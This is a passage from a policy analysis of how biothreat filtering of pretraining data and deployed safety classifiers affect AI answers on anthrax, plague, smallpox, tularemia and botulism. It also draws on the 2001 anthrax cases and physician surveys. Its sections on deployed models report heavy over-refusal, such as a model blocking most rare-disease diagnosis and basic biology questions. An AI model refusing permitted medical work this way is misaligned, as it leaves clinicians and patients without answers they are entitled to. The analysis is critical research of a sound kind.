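The simplest way to keep more clinical text is to use a looser filter. EleutherAI's extra-weak filter removed 0.94 percent of pretraining documents, about a ninth of what the strong filter removed. The team released the resulting model but reported no test scores for it. The model may still lack most of the unfiltered model's proxy knowledge, in which case the stricter filters discarded tens of millions of documents for little benefit. Or it might retain nearly as much of it as the unfiltered model, and developers would have to choose between safety and medical knowledge.

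Some developers may make up for a poor classifier by setting a very low threshold, so that the filter removes more text. Rathi and Radford found that this can work when models are large enough, because they relearn the harmless material from the remaining text, although performance drops broadly. Plenty of text exists on biology as a whole, but a filter that removed 95 percent of the writing on a rare disease such as tularemia could leave too little for a model to relearn the treatment.

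A cautious developer may also remove neighboring subjects deliberately. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested two filters for removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. The weaker filter removed only articles labeled as biology. The stronger one also removed articles on chemistry, medicine and health, and the earth and environment, because these were the most likely to contain biology. A developer who applied the same reasoning to biological weapons would make infectious disease medicine one of the first subjects to remove.

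Replacing removed text with harmless biology may protect general knowledge. EleutherAI's weakly filtered model, which was trained on replacement documents during annealing, did better on MMLU than the strongly filtered one. The replacement documents could help explain the difference, although the weak filter also removed fewer documents. To preserve knowledge of the five diseases, the replacement would have to be clinical text about them.

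That amounts to exempting trusted sources, and none of these teams reports testing an exemption. A developer could keep a short list of official documents, such as CDC's guidelines and corrections, have physicians and biosecurity specialists read them once, and add the approved ones to the training data regardless of their filter scores. Five guidelines of 20,000 tokens each would make up 0.0002 percent of a 50-billion-token annealing stage.

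A model might not learn much from one copy of each guideline, but 100 copies of each would still take up only 0.02 percent of the annealing data. Rewritten versions might work better than exact repeats. A developer could have a language model turn the guidelines into lectures and exams, as EleutherAI did with papers for its classifier, as long as someone checked the doses. Rathi and Radford think developers could train removed material back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, so developers could even add the guidelines at the end of training.

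Developers can also train a model on everything but keep the sensitive knowledge in separate modules. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes doing this with virology papers. Each sensitive subject has its own module of about 49 million parameters, alongside a main model of roughly 800 million, and the developer controls who can use each module. However, the labels apply to whole collections, so a paper on treating smallpox patients would end up in the same module as the laboratory research. A family doctor using the public version would then have no access to the treatment paper or the research, though an approved hospital would.

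Some techniques would make a mistaken label more damaging than ordinary filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi regularly adjusted their models during pretraining to become worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents, and the models lost medical knowledge well beyond those documents. EleutherAI tried training on biology papers that a model had rewritten to be false, which didn't clearly improve on filtering alone. One set of rewriting instructions kept the word "anthrax" but changed all the information about it. If either process included a treatment guideline by mistake, the model would learn to get it wrong.

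### Answering from a supplied guideline

A model can use a guideline supplied in its prompt even if it didn't learn that guideline in training. EleutherAI tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet from the abstract of a paper in WMDP's forget collection. The models answered once from memory and once with the abstract in the prompt. With the abstract, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one.

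This is the most encouraging result so far for clinicians. A hospital tool that finds CDC's current plague guideline and passes it to the model could give good answers even if the filter had removed every plague document from the training data. It would also avoid the outdated advice that a model trained on old web pages may repeat, with or without filtering.

The test was much easier than clinical work. Its questions were meant to be trivial for a nonexpert given the abstract, whereas a physician may need to combine a patient's age, pregnancy and allergies with several tables. EleutherAI trained its models on passages of at most 2,048 tokens, about a tenth the length of a long guideline. Newer models can read far more at once, but the tool still has to find the right documents (three and an erratum for anthrax).

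How well a model can use supplied text may also depend on how much related knowledge the filter left in its training data. EleutherAI's models still had most general knowledge of biology and medicine. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models had almost no medical knowledge, and when a question contained medical terms, the models could repeat the terms but almost never used them correctly. A biothreat filter that removed only the guidelines would probably leave a model able to understand them when supplied, while one that removed most of infectious disease medicine might not.

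Looking things up also works only once someone suspects the disease. If a doctor describes a fever, a cough and a swollen gland but doesn't mention rabbits or ticks, the description may never trigger a search for tularemia, so the model has to suggest the disease from memory.

Safeguards added after pretraining can also interfere with a model's ability to use text it looks up. EleutherAI tested circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and found that it impaired the model's answers even when the model was given the abstract. The team suggests that companies running their own models could give only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge. CDC's guidelines are already public, so a company would have little reason to restrict access to them.

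## How deployed models answer medical questions near the filter's subject

Clinicians mostly use models that companies have released, whose failures are harder to interpret than those of EleutherAI's matched research models. A released model can fail a question about plague because it never learned the answer, because its developer trained it to refuse, or because a separate classifier blocked the reply. Filtering the pretraining data could explain only the first.

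### Telling ignorance from refusal

A model that lacks knowledge will usually still answer, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did when they gave wrong accounts of botulism. A tester can check for missing knowledge by repeating the question with the CDC's guideline in the prompt. If the answer changes from wrong to right, the model probably lacked the information.

A model trained to refuse typically writes a reply, often with a reason. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sorts these reasons into 16 categories, including claims that the model can't do the task and references to a safety policy. The stated reason is only a clue to why the model refused, since a model could claim it can't answer questions on a subject it has learned to avoid.

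When a classifier blocks a response, it often leaves no text. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes what developers receive through Anthropic's API, the interface that lets other software use the model. The response includes a "refusal" code and usually a label, such as "bio", for the classifier that blocked it. The label helps developers distinguish a classifier block from the model's own refusal, which can produce the same code.

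Refusals are not evidence about pretraining filters, because a model can refuse questions it could answer correctly. If a classifier blocks every question about smallpox, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model learned anything about the disease. High accuracy on the remaining questions doesn't show that it did, since those questions are probably the furthest from the filter's subject.

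Wrong answers are better evidence of filtering, but they don't prove it. The developer may never have collected the relevant guideline, or the model may have learned it poorly. Distinguishing these explanations requires matched models trained with and without the filter, which companies don't release.

### Claude Fable 5 on eight medical benchmarks

*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, July 2026) provides the clearest example of refusals obscuring medical knowledge. The researchers tested Anthropic's Fable 5 on four text benchmarks and four with images, scoring answers against fixed keys and counting refusals separately from errors. For comparison, they also tested two earlier Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

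| Benchmark | Content | Fable 5 refused | Fable 5 correct, when it answered | Best other model, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US medical licensing questions | 17.4% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | Questions about a supplied abstract | 20.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA, text | Specialist exam questions | 12.4% | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| MedXpertQA, images | Specialist questions with images | 8.0% | 80.2% | 67.2% |
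| PathVQA | Images of diseased tissue | 41.5% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench | Diagnosis of rare diseases | 99.4% | Only 6 usable answers | 27.7% |

These six benchmarks account for all 1,945 refusals, so Fable 5 refused none of the 429 questions on the other two, which used radiology images. The three comparison models refused at most 0.4 percent of questions on any text benchmark.

The last two columns cover different questions, so Fable 5 could have gained an advantage by refusing hard ones. That seems unlikely on MedQA. Fable 5 didn't correctly answer 258 questions, including 222 it refused. All three other models answered 215 of the 258 correctly, so all three must have been right on at least 179 of the refused questions.

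Okonkwo and colleagues found that Step 1 of the licensing exam, which covers basic science, accounted for 92.3 percent of the MedQA questions Fable 5 refused but only 45.1 percent of those it answered. By those figures, it refused about 30 percent of Step 1 questions and 3 percent of the more clinical ones. Fable 5 might therefore have been much more likely to refuse a question about how anthrax toxin damages cells than one about which antibiotic to prescribe, although both topics belong in an anthrax guideline.

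Fable 5's refusals on RareBench are harder to explain. Each question lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible diagnoses. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases, and when the researchers reran the refused cases with a plainer prompt, it still refused 1,011. Its first diagnosis was correct in 39.4 percent of the 104 cases it then answered, compared with 20.9 to 27.7 percent for the other models on the full benchmark. The 104 cases may have been unusually easy, but the model could correctly diagnose some of the cases it had first refused.

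Fable 5 refused 99.7 percent of the cases in one collection, mostly inherited metabolic disorders in children, and 48.8 percent in another, where the cases it answered were mainly autoimmune diseases in adults. Neither group of diseases has any obvious connection to weapons. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these refusal rates to the original prompt, but the figures for the collections add up to the 1,011 refusals in the second run. The model also answered two cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue, and refused a third.

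A much smaller test, described in the anonymous June 2026 report *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, had similar results. It used 120 MMLU questions, 15 from each of eight subjects. Fable 5 blocked all 15 questions on high school biology, 11 on virology and 8 on college medicine, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The percentages are very rough with only 15 questions per subject, but a difference between 15 and zero is unlikely to be due to chance.

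### What the classifier was meant to cover

Okonkwo and colleagues could not identify the cause of the refusals. They suggest that either Anthropic's biology classifier acted well outside its stated scope or an undisclosed safeguard was involved. As evidence of that scope, they cite an example from Anthropic's launch announcement about predicting how genetic changes affect a virus's outer shell, which has little in common with a child's metabolic disorder.

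In the same announcement, Anthropic described a much wider scope. Fable 5 would, for the time being, hand over "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to Opus 4.8, because the company preferred overly broad safeguards to a later release. Blocking ordinary biochemistry questions was therefore consistent with the announced policy. The researchers also note that Anthropic reported the safeguards acting in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. That average covers everyone using the model, including people writing software, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards act during a run of medical questions.

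According to Bricken and colleagues, the biology classifier looked for laboratory methods and molecular mechanisms, which fits the high refusal rate on Step 1 questions. This might also explain some of the RareBench refusals, because a list of symptoms for a metabolic disorder can read like a list of chemicals, but that is only a guess. Okonkwo and colleagues tested whether RareBench cases heavy in mechanisms drew more refusals and found refusal rates of 100.0 percent for those cases and 99.4 percent for the others. However, the model refused nearly everything in that run, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

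They had also expected Opus 4.8 to answer the blocked questions, but none of the 1,945 refusals showed any sign of this. Bricken and colleagues explain that developers using the API must request this fallback with every call and otherwise receive a refusal, so the missing fallback doesn't indicate a hidden safeguard. The "bio" label could have settled much of the uncertainty, but the study's list of logged data includes the stop code and not the label.

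Of the 305 refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning before the reply was blocked, so missing medical training data can't explain those 39 refusals.

Refusals also matter less to users when another model answers instead. If Opus 4.8 had answered the 222 refused MedQA questions, the combined accuracy would have been between 93.8 and 97.2 percent, compared with the 79.7 percent Fable 5 scored with refusals counted as errors. A doctor using Anthropic's own app would normally get this second answer, but a hospital that built its own tool without setting up the fallback would get no answer to a refused question.

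*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that several independent organizations also could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or routed them to Opus 4.8. When prompts are rerouted, a careless tester could record Opus's medical knowledge as Fable's.

### How the safeguards have changed

Anthropic has replaced the classifier behind the July results. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology queries blocked. It rewrote the rules with outside advice and retrained the classifier. The company said users should see far fewer interruptions on symptoms, lab results and clinical tasks.

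If refusals on MedQA fell by the same 85 percent, the rate would drop from 17.4 to about 2.6 percent. This estimate is rough because Anthropic measured the 85 percent drop on its own products, where people ask different questions from those on a licensing exam.

The improvement may also be smaller for biodefense medicine than for medicine in general. After the update, Anthropic still redirected requests it considered dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Smallpox is a viral disease and botulism is caused by a toxin, so questions about treating them may be more likely to trigger the classifier than questions about diabetes. Refusals could fall 85 percent overall while most refusals of questions about these diseases remain.

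The next version kept the same approach. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the newer safeguards intervene 85 percent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, while life sciences research queries still go to an Opus model. Vetted scientists can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has looser restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* introduces a newer version. Repeating the July study on it would show whether the gains hold outside Anthropic's own tests.

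The current safeguards could also interfere with tools that look up guidelines. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results. A doctor could ask a harmless question about a fever and have it blocked because the tool had retrieved CDC's plague guideline. The 200 refusals on PubMedQA suggest this risk, since every question came with the abstract needed to answer it. Supplying text restored the accuracy of EleutherAI's filtered models, but it doesn't help when a classifier blocks a request because of that text.

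Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that beneficial work in the life sciences can still trigger the "bio" label. It also lists biology among the categories with low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. Both can be true, because a classifier that rarely makes mistakes across millions of conversations could still misclassify many conversations about one small medical subject.

### Harmless questions in other benchmarks

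Fable 5 at launch was an extreme case. For the BioTIER benchmark, Marshall and colleagues gave 52 models 144 harmless biology prompts, ten times each. Most models answered more than 98 percent. Two Anthropic models scored lowest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 76.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 at 78.7 percent. Several other Anthropic models scored between 86.3 and 89.4 percent.

Most of the prompts that the two lowest-scoring models refused were on what Marshall and colleagues call close-to-boundary themes, which include virology, biosafety and bioweapons. These are the closest match in BioTIER to biodefense medicine, and they make up ten of its 24 harmless themes. If prompts were spread evenly across themes, 60 would be on these ten, and Sonnet 4.6's average of about 34 refusals could amount to more than half of those 60.

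General medical exams can miss a model's tendency to refuse harmless biology questions. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 were among the models that refused harmless BioTIER prompts most often, yet Okonkwo and colleagues found that the two models refused no more than 0.4 percent of MedQA questions. A hospital that chose a model for its MedQA results would not learn from them that the model might refuse a question about smallpox.

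BioTIER's graders checked whether a response contained the substance of what the user had asked for, but not whether it was correct. A model that recommended the wrong antibiotic for tularemia would get full credit. The high scores therefore show that most models will discuss these subjects, not that their answers are accurate.

*RefusalBench* tests models on protein design, which is further from clinical work. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of prompts in which only the target protein changes and the task stays the same. The harmless version uses a human protein from a database of drug targets. About 18 percent of the 19 models' responses to these harmless prompts helped only in part. A score based only on outright refusals would count such replies as answers, which would be a serious error if a reply to a medical question left out a child's dose.

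Across all the prompts, Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others, after adjusting for task type and risk level. The estimate is imprecise, with a range of roughly 6 to 78 when the analysis allows for similarities among responses from the same model. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals had the same recorded reason, so the team attributes them mainly to the company's access system rather than to the model's assessment of each request.

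*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in longer research tasks. Fourteen experts adapted 61 routine tasks from published studies, and the team ran them on 16 combinations of a model and the software controlling it. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent. Most refusals came from the companies' filters before the model could reason about the task. In one setup with GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40 percent of the tasks and the model declined another 4 percent.

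Wintermute and colleagues conclude that refusals depend more on a request's wording than on its biology. One routine task involves designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as researchers do when developing antivenom, and the word "toxin" alone could set off a filter. A botulism antitoxin project would use the same word. The team based its conclusion on the overall pattern of refusals and did not test different wordings of the same biology. The problem they describe closely resembles the one with EleutherAI's blocklist.

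The routine tasks are also more sensitive than most clinical questions. Wintermute and colleagues do not consider every refusal a mistake, because some of the research has both helpful and harmful uses. A system that refuses 74 percent of laboratory tasks would not necessarily refuse 74 percent of questions about treating anthrax.

### Questions about the five diseases

None of these benchmarks focuses on clinical care for anthrax, smallpox, plague, tularemia or botulism, or on emergency treatment after a chemical attack. MedQA probably contains a few relevant questions, but Okonkwo and colleagues don't score them separately, so the overall result is weak evidence of how well models answer questions about these diseases.

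A test of released models could reuse the paired clinical questions proposed for the research models, with a more detailed scoring sheet. Testers would run the questions through both the public app and the API and record which model replied. They would also record whether each answer was correct, wrong or incomplete, whether the model itself refused, and whether a classifier blocked the answer.

Suppose a model refused 30 of 100 questions about plague and 2 of 100 about leptospirosis, but was equally accurate on the questions it answered about each disease. The safeguards would be the obvious problem, and the developer could adjust them without retraining the model. If the model refused none of the questions but got far more of the plague questions wrong, the likely problem would be missing knowledge. Only the developer could find out whether a pretraining filter had caused it, by checking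 whether the filter had removed any of the guidelines.

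## What outbreaks show clinicians need to know

The harm from a wrong answer about anthrax or plague depends partly on what the doctor would have done without it. The 2001 anthrax cases are the best record of what doctors do without such an answer, because some suspected anthrax early and others sent their patients home.

### How a Florida hospital recognized anthrax

Robert Stevens, a 63-year-old photo editor, arrived at an emergency department in Palm Beach County on October 2, 2001, feverish, vomiting and confused. The doctor on duty suspected bacterial meningitis and started antibiotics. Little about Stevens suggested a lung infection. He had no cough, chest pain or shortness of breath, according to *Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax* (2001), which describes the first ten inhalational cases.

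Hours later another doctor took a sample of spinal fluid, which was cloudy. The Seattle Times' *How Florida doctors diagnosed anthrax* (2001) compares the bacteria under the microscope to blue boxcars. *Index Case of Fatal Inhalational Anthrax Due to Bioterrorism* (Bush, Abrams and colleagues, 2001) describes many large rods, singly and in chains, an appearance that few causes of meningitis share.

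Larry Bush, an infectious disease specialist, saw the slide at about 8:15 a.m. and told a technologist that it could be anthrax. US doctors had last reported an inhalational case in 1976, but Bush knew of reports that suspected terrorists had lived and taken flying lessons in the county. In *Anthrax*, Kaye and Bush (2018) credit the diagnosis to the old-fashioned habit of looking at the slide in person. It also helped that the laboratory staff had trained for bioterrorism and knew which tests to run next. The state laboratory confirmed anthrax on October 4, and Stevens died the next day.

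A doctor today could describe that slide to a language model in one sentence, and a useful model would list anthrax as a possibility. Microbiology textbooks also describe the bacterium's shape, so a model might still learn it if a filter removed the clinical guidelines.

The diagnosis led quickly to a second one. A 73-year-old man who delivered mail at Stevens's workplace had entered a Miami hospital on October 1, a day before Stevens, and his doctors were treating him for pneumonia. They reported his case to the health department on October 4. Traeger, Wiersma and colleagues (2002) write in *First Case of Bioterrorism-Related Inhalational Anthrax in the United States* that investigators recommended antibiotics to 1,114 people who had spent time in the building, and checked more than 500 intensive care charts without finding another case.

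### Patients whom doctors sent home

Three of the first ten patients with inhalational anthrax went home after their first visit to a doctor or emergency department. A fourth got treatment for bronchitis.

| Patient | First visit | What doctors did | Effective antibiotic that day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington postal worker, 55 | October 18 | Diagnosed a viral illness | No | Died October 21 |
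| Washington postal worker, 47 | October 21 | Gave fluids and discharged him | No | Died October 22 |
| State Department mail contractor, 59 | October 24 | Suspected a viral illness, but took blood cultures | Yes | Survived |
| New Jersey mail sorter, 43 | October 16 | Diagnosed bronchitis | Yes | Survived |

The two survivors got a suitable drug before anyone diagnosed anthrax. The contractor went home with ciprofloxacin, and the hospital called him back the next day when bacteria grew in his blood. The mail sorter's doctor prescribed levofloxacin, a related drug. A patient with the wrong diagnosis could therefore still get a suitable drug, and any estimate of harm from wrong answers has to allow for that.

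Eight of the ten patients first sought care in the early stage of the illness. Six of them received an effective antibiotic the same day, and all six lived. The other two, the Washington postal workers, did not, and both died. If treatment had made no difference and two of the eight were going to die anyway, the probability that it would be those two was 1 in 28. The remaining two patients, including Stevens, were already severely ill when they first got an effective drug, and both died.

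Sixty percent of the ten patients lived, compared with fewer than 15 percent in earlier reports. Ten patients are too few for a precise estimate, and the survivors also had modern intensive care.

Ordinary tests could have raised suspicion. All ten patients had abnormal chest X-rays, although doctors first read two of them as normal. Bacteria grew in every blood culture taken before antibiotics, typically within 18 hours. Cultures taken afterward stayed negative, so doctors had to know to draw blood before starting treatment.

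The 2001 cases also changed the description of the disease. Drenching sweats were prominent in these patients, though earlier reports had not emphasized them. None of the ten had the brief improvement before the final decline that some earlier reports described. A model trained only on older textbooks might predict the improvement and omit the sweats.

Medical knowledge alone would not have saved everyone. *Inhalational Anthrax Outbreak among Postal Workers, Washington, D.C., 2001* reports that a Virginia hospital admitted a worker from the same Washington mail facility with suspected inhalational anthrax late on October 19. CDC staff visited the building the next day. On October 21, an emergency department still sent home the 47-year-old, one of the two men who died. In an NIH release, Luciana Borio, lead author of *Death due to bioterrorism-related inhalational anthrax* (2001), said that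 neither man had symptoms that would normally call for more tests. Henry Masur, a critical care specialist, said in the same release that doctors were unlikely to consider such a rare disease without a warning that it was in the community.

A language model would have had the same problem. Given fever, vomiting and a normal-looking X-ray, it should rank influenza or a stomach infection far above anthrax. It could do better only if it prompted for the patient's workplace, or if the doctor mentioned the mail facility.

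### Tests of physicians' knowledge

A 2005 study by Cosgrove, Perl and colleagues still appears to be the most thorough test of whether doctors can recognize these diseases. They gave 631 physicians at 30 US internal medicine training programs written cases of smallpox, anthrax, botulism and plague, along with cases of common illnesses that resemble them. The physicians then took an online course and a second test.

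| Disease | Correct diagnosis before the course | Correct management before the course |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 70.5% | 17.0% |
| Smallpox | 50.7% | 14.6% |
| Botulism | 49.6% | 60.2% |
| Plague | 16.3% | 9.7% |
| Average | 46.8% | 25.4% |
| Average after the course | 79.0% | 79.1% |

Senior physicians did better than trainees, but more advanced trainees did no better than beginners. The trainees evidently learned little from ordinary hospital experience about diseases they never saw.

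The scores may be higher than doctors would achieve in practice, where nothing prompts them to think of bioterrorism. According to CIDRAP's *Physicians falter on test of bioterrorism awareness*, the participants knew they were taking bioterrorism training, and publicity about the 2001 letters had probably made anthrax easier to recognize. The second test also came right after the course, so it doesn't show how much anyone remembered a year later.

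The weak scores matter for filtering because most of the physicians would have had no reason to doubt a model that confidently gave the wrong treatment for plague. Fewer than one in ten of these answers on managing plague were right. But the gain from the course suggests that a doctor with the right document at hand needs to remember much less.

*On the front lines*, a survey of 614 family physicians in October 2001, also suggests that access to information matters. The odds that a physician reported knowing what to do in an attack were 3.9 times as high among those with bioterrorism training, and 6.4 times as high among those who knew how to get information during an attack. The two margins of error overlap, and the survey measured physicians' confidence more than their skill.

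Later studies also mostly measure confidence. Depending on the disease, between 49 and 71 percent of 820 physicians in the Yale New Haven Health System said in 2004 that they were not confident about recognizing anthrax, botulism, plague, tularemia or viral hemorrhagic fevers. *Assessment of community healthcare providers ability and willingness to respond to emergencies*, a 2010 survey in Florida, found physicians weak at recognizing illness from a possible deliberate exposure. In a 2021 survey at a Turkish university, 16.5 percent of 471 senior health students thought they knew enough about biological, chemical and nuclear attacks.

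*Knowledge, attitudes, and practices associated with bioterrorism preparedness in healthcare workers*, a 2023 review, found that questionnaires covered lists of agents more often than early signs of disease. Nobody seems to have repeated the Cosgrove test in the United States, so there is no good figure for how well today's doctors would do on it, with or without AI.

### The same advice in ordinary practice

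Most doctors who need this guidance will be treating someone who fell ill naturally. In July 2025 a resident of northern Arizona died of pneumonic plague, the form the 2000 JAMA statement focused on. The antibiotics are the same whether the patient was infected by an animal or in an attack.

Tularemia is more common than plague, and the CDC reports that its annual US rate from 2011 to 2022 was 56 percent higher than in the previous decade. Unlike pneumonic plague, it can go on for weeks before a doctor suspects it, and several antibiotics that doctors commonly try first for skin infections or pneumonia don't work well against it.

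In late 2025, contaminated infant formula caused a botulism outbreak that put dozens of US babies in the hospital. Infants get a different antitoxin from adults, and CDC's 2021 botulism guideline doesn't cover infants. A model whose training data on botulism included only that guideline could give a pediatrician advice meant for adult patients.

Smallpox countermeasures have been the most widely used. More than 30,000 people in the United States caught mpox in the outbreak that began in 2022, and clinics gave over a million doses of the smallpox vaccine JYNNEOS. In two NIH-sponsored trials reported in 2024, the smallpox antiviral tecovirimat did not heal mpox sores faster than a placebo. If a filter removed recent papers because they mention smallpox, a model could learn about the early hopes for the drug but not the trial results.

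### How doctors now use AI

In October 2026, Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues published in JAMA the first large study of doctors' questions to an AI tool. They analyzed about 271 million queries that 952,008 US clinicians had sent to OpenEvidence, a medical search platform, since January 2024. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that monthly users grew from 355 to 703,265 by June 2026. Three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence, and the team did not check whether the tool's answers were right.

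Just over half of the queries concerned a decision about a patient, and 13.9 percent concerned diagnosis. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that 35 to 88 percent of questions, depending on the specialty, fell outside the clinician's own field. The share was highest in emergency medicine, and several of the 2001 patients first went to an emergency department.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* covers AI tools in general. Of the physicians who answered, 72 percent used AI for at least one purpose at work. The headline figure of 81 percent also includes those who weren't sure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39 percent, up from 13 percent in 2024. Only 17 percent used AI to help with diagnosis.

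Clinicians' habits have changed a lot. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) recalls an observation of 103 family physicians around 2000. The physicians looked for answers to 36 percent of the questions that came up, spent less than two minutes on each, and consulted a computer only ten times.

Whether a training data filter affects these doctors depends on where their AI tool gets its answers. OpenEvidence searches licensed medical literature and cites what it finds, as *OpenEvidence Assessment* explains. EMARKETER reports that the collection holds 35 million items and that, according to the company, the tool won't answer without solid evidence. A doctor who asks it about treating tularemia could get the 2025 CDC guideline no matter what a filter had removed from the model's training data.

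Search can also return outdated guidance. OpenEvidence has a content agreement with JAMA, so a search there could turn up the working group's 2001 tularemia advice, which CDC has since replaced.

General chatbots are harder to classify, because many can search the web but don't do so for every question. OpenEvidence (2026) reported on a Stanford-Harvard experiment with 101 physicians, in which one group could use any tool they liked on real clinical cases. That group used OpenEvidence for 22.3 percent of their responses and all other outside AI tools combined for 19.8 percent. The company chose which result to publicize. The experiment doesn't show how often the other tools answered without searching, but it suggests that physicians like these rely on a model without a search for at most roughly 20 percent of their responses.

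### An estimate of the cost

These figures allow a rough estimate of how many deaths filtering might add:

added deaths = N × r × e × h

Here N is the number of patients, and r is the chance that a clinician follows the answer of an unaided model (one that answers from memory). The added error rate, e, is how much more often a filtered model is wrong than an unfiltered one. The last term, h, is the chance that such an error kills a patient who would otherwise have lived.

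All four inputs are assumptions, some better grounded than others:

- **Patients.** An ordinary year has about 500 US cases of the five diseases, mostly tularemia and infant botulism. The mass exposure is an imaginary anthrax attack that makes 10,000 people ill.
- **Reliance.** Doctors use general AI tools in 20 percent of cases, and a quarter of those answers come from memory, which makes 5 percent.
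- **Added errors.** Filtering adds 10 percentage points, close to the 8 to 12 points that EleutherAI's main filtered models lost on proxy questions. The loss on clinical questions could be much smaller or somewhat larger.
- **Deaths per error.** The figure is 5 percent in an ordinary year, since most tularemia patients survive even if treatment starts late, and 50 percent for inhalational anthrax. The 2001 cases suggest a higher risk when treatment is late, but some patients would get an effective drug despite the error.

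| | Ordinary year | Mass exposure, no warning | Mass exposure, warning after 500 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 10,000 | 500, then 9,500 |
| Reliance on an unaided model | 5% | 5% | 5%, then 1% |
| Added errors | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Deaths per added error | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Added deaths | 0.125 | 25 | 6 |

In ordinary years, the formula gives about one added death every eight years. The mass exposure would add 25 deaths if doctors kept using AI as usual throughout, but that is unlikely because health departments would send every hospital the treatment advice as soon as they recognized the attack. If the warning came after the first 500 patients and cut reliance on unaided models to 1 percent, added deaths would fall to about 6. For an attack the size of the one in 2001, which had 11 inhalational cases, the formula gives 0.03 added deaths.

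A mass exposure is also far less likely than an ordinary year. If one happened once a century on average, which is a guess, its 6 to 25 added deaths would average 0.06 to 0.25 a year, about the same as the added deaths from natural disease.

The ordinary-year result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Filtering would add more than three deaths a year if reliance, added errors and deaths per error were all three times as high, and about one death every 200 years if all three were a third as high. The formula also leaves out survivors, such as a botulism patient who spends extra weeks on a ventilator because the antitoxin came late. Including mpox would add many patients but few deaths.

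The formula's biggest omission is the effect of the first diagnosis on other people. It treats each mistake as harming one person, but Bush's diagnosis of the first patient led to preventive antibiotics for more than a thousand. With the same inputs, filtering would have a 0.5 percent chance of causing a doctor to miss the first case. If that delayed the response by a day, and each day of delay led to 200 more deaths, filtering would add one death on average. The true figure is probably lower, because in a large attack patients would arrive at several hospitals at once, and only one doctor would need to make the diagnosis.

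The estimate compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one, not with a doctor working alone. If a filtered model recognized plague in half of all cases and an unfiltered one in 60 percent, the filtered model would still do far better than the physicians Cosgrove and colleagues tested.

Reliance on unaided models is also the easiest input to change. If a hospital gave its doctors a tool that searched current guidelines for every clinical question, and this cut reliance from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, expected deaths would fall by 90 percent with no change to the filter.

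## Earlier decisions about restricting defensive research

Even a few additional deaths would be hard to justify if removing defensive writing from training data did not improve security. Officials, scientists and journal editors argued over a similar trade-off after the 2001 anthrax letters, when deciding whether to keep such writing from human readers.

### Government documents withdrawn in 2002

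On March 19, 2002, White House chief of staff Andrew Card sent federal agencies a memorandum titled *Action to Safeguard Information Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Card, 2002). He told them to protect any government information that could reasonably be expected to help someone develop or use weapons of mass destruction, "regardless of its age". Agencies had 90 days to report back, according to *Federal agencies told to protect 'sensitive but unclassified' records* (RCFP, 2002), a notice from a press freedom group.

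The order applied to documents that were already public. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2002) collected that month's press coverage, including a report that the government was withdrawing thousands of documents that had been public for years. In another article, public interest advocates warned that the order was so vague that it could remove information valuable for public safety. It is unclear how many of the documents were medical.

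Card also wanted agencies to protect "sensitive but unclassified" information but didn't define it. *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns* (Shea, 2003), a report for Congress, found that the State, Energy and Defense departments each described such information differently. In October 2002, the presidents of the National Academies objected that both science and security would suffer without a clear line between what scientists could and couldn't publish. They wanted the government to keep relying on classification, its policy for fundamental research since 1985. The Defense Department had drafted a rule that could have required prepublication review of all the research it funded, but withdrew it after criticism from academics and some of its own staff.

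Biothreat filters can use equally loose categories. Card asked agencies in his memorandum to weigh each case against the benefits of open scientific exchange. EleutherAI, however, instructed its labeling model to mark borderline documents as unwanted, which would include a borderline guideline regardless of its medical value.

### What journal editors decided

The American Society for Microbiology publishes several journals on infectious disease. After the attacks, some authors asked to leave out details that other scientists would need to repeat their experiments. The society's president, Ronald Atlas, told Congress in October 2002 that journals must publish papers intact, because scientists have to be able to check one another's work.

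The society instead gave a special review to manuscripts on select agents, the pathogens and toxins whose possession US law restricts, and to any others that reviewers thought someone could misuse. Shea reports that only two of 14,000 manuscripts raised security concerns. Editors made an exception to the rule against omissions when they asked for changes to parts of a paper they published in March 2003.

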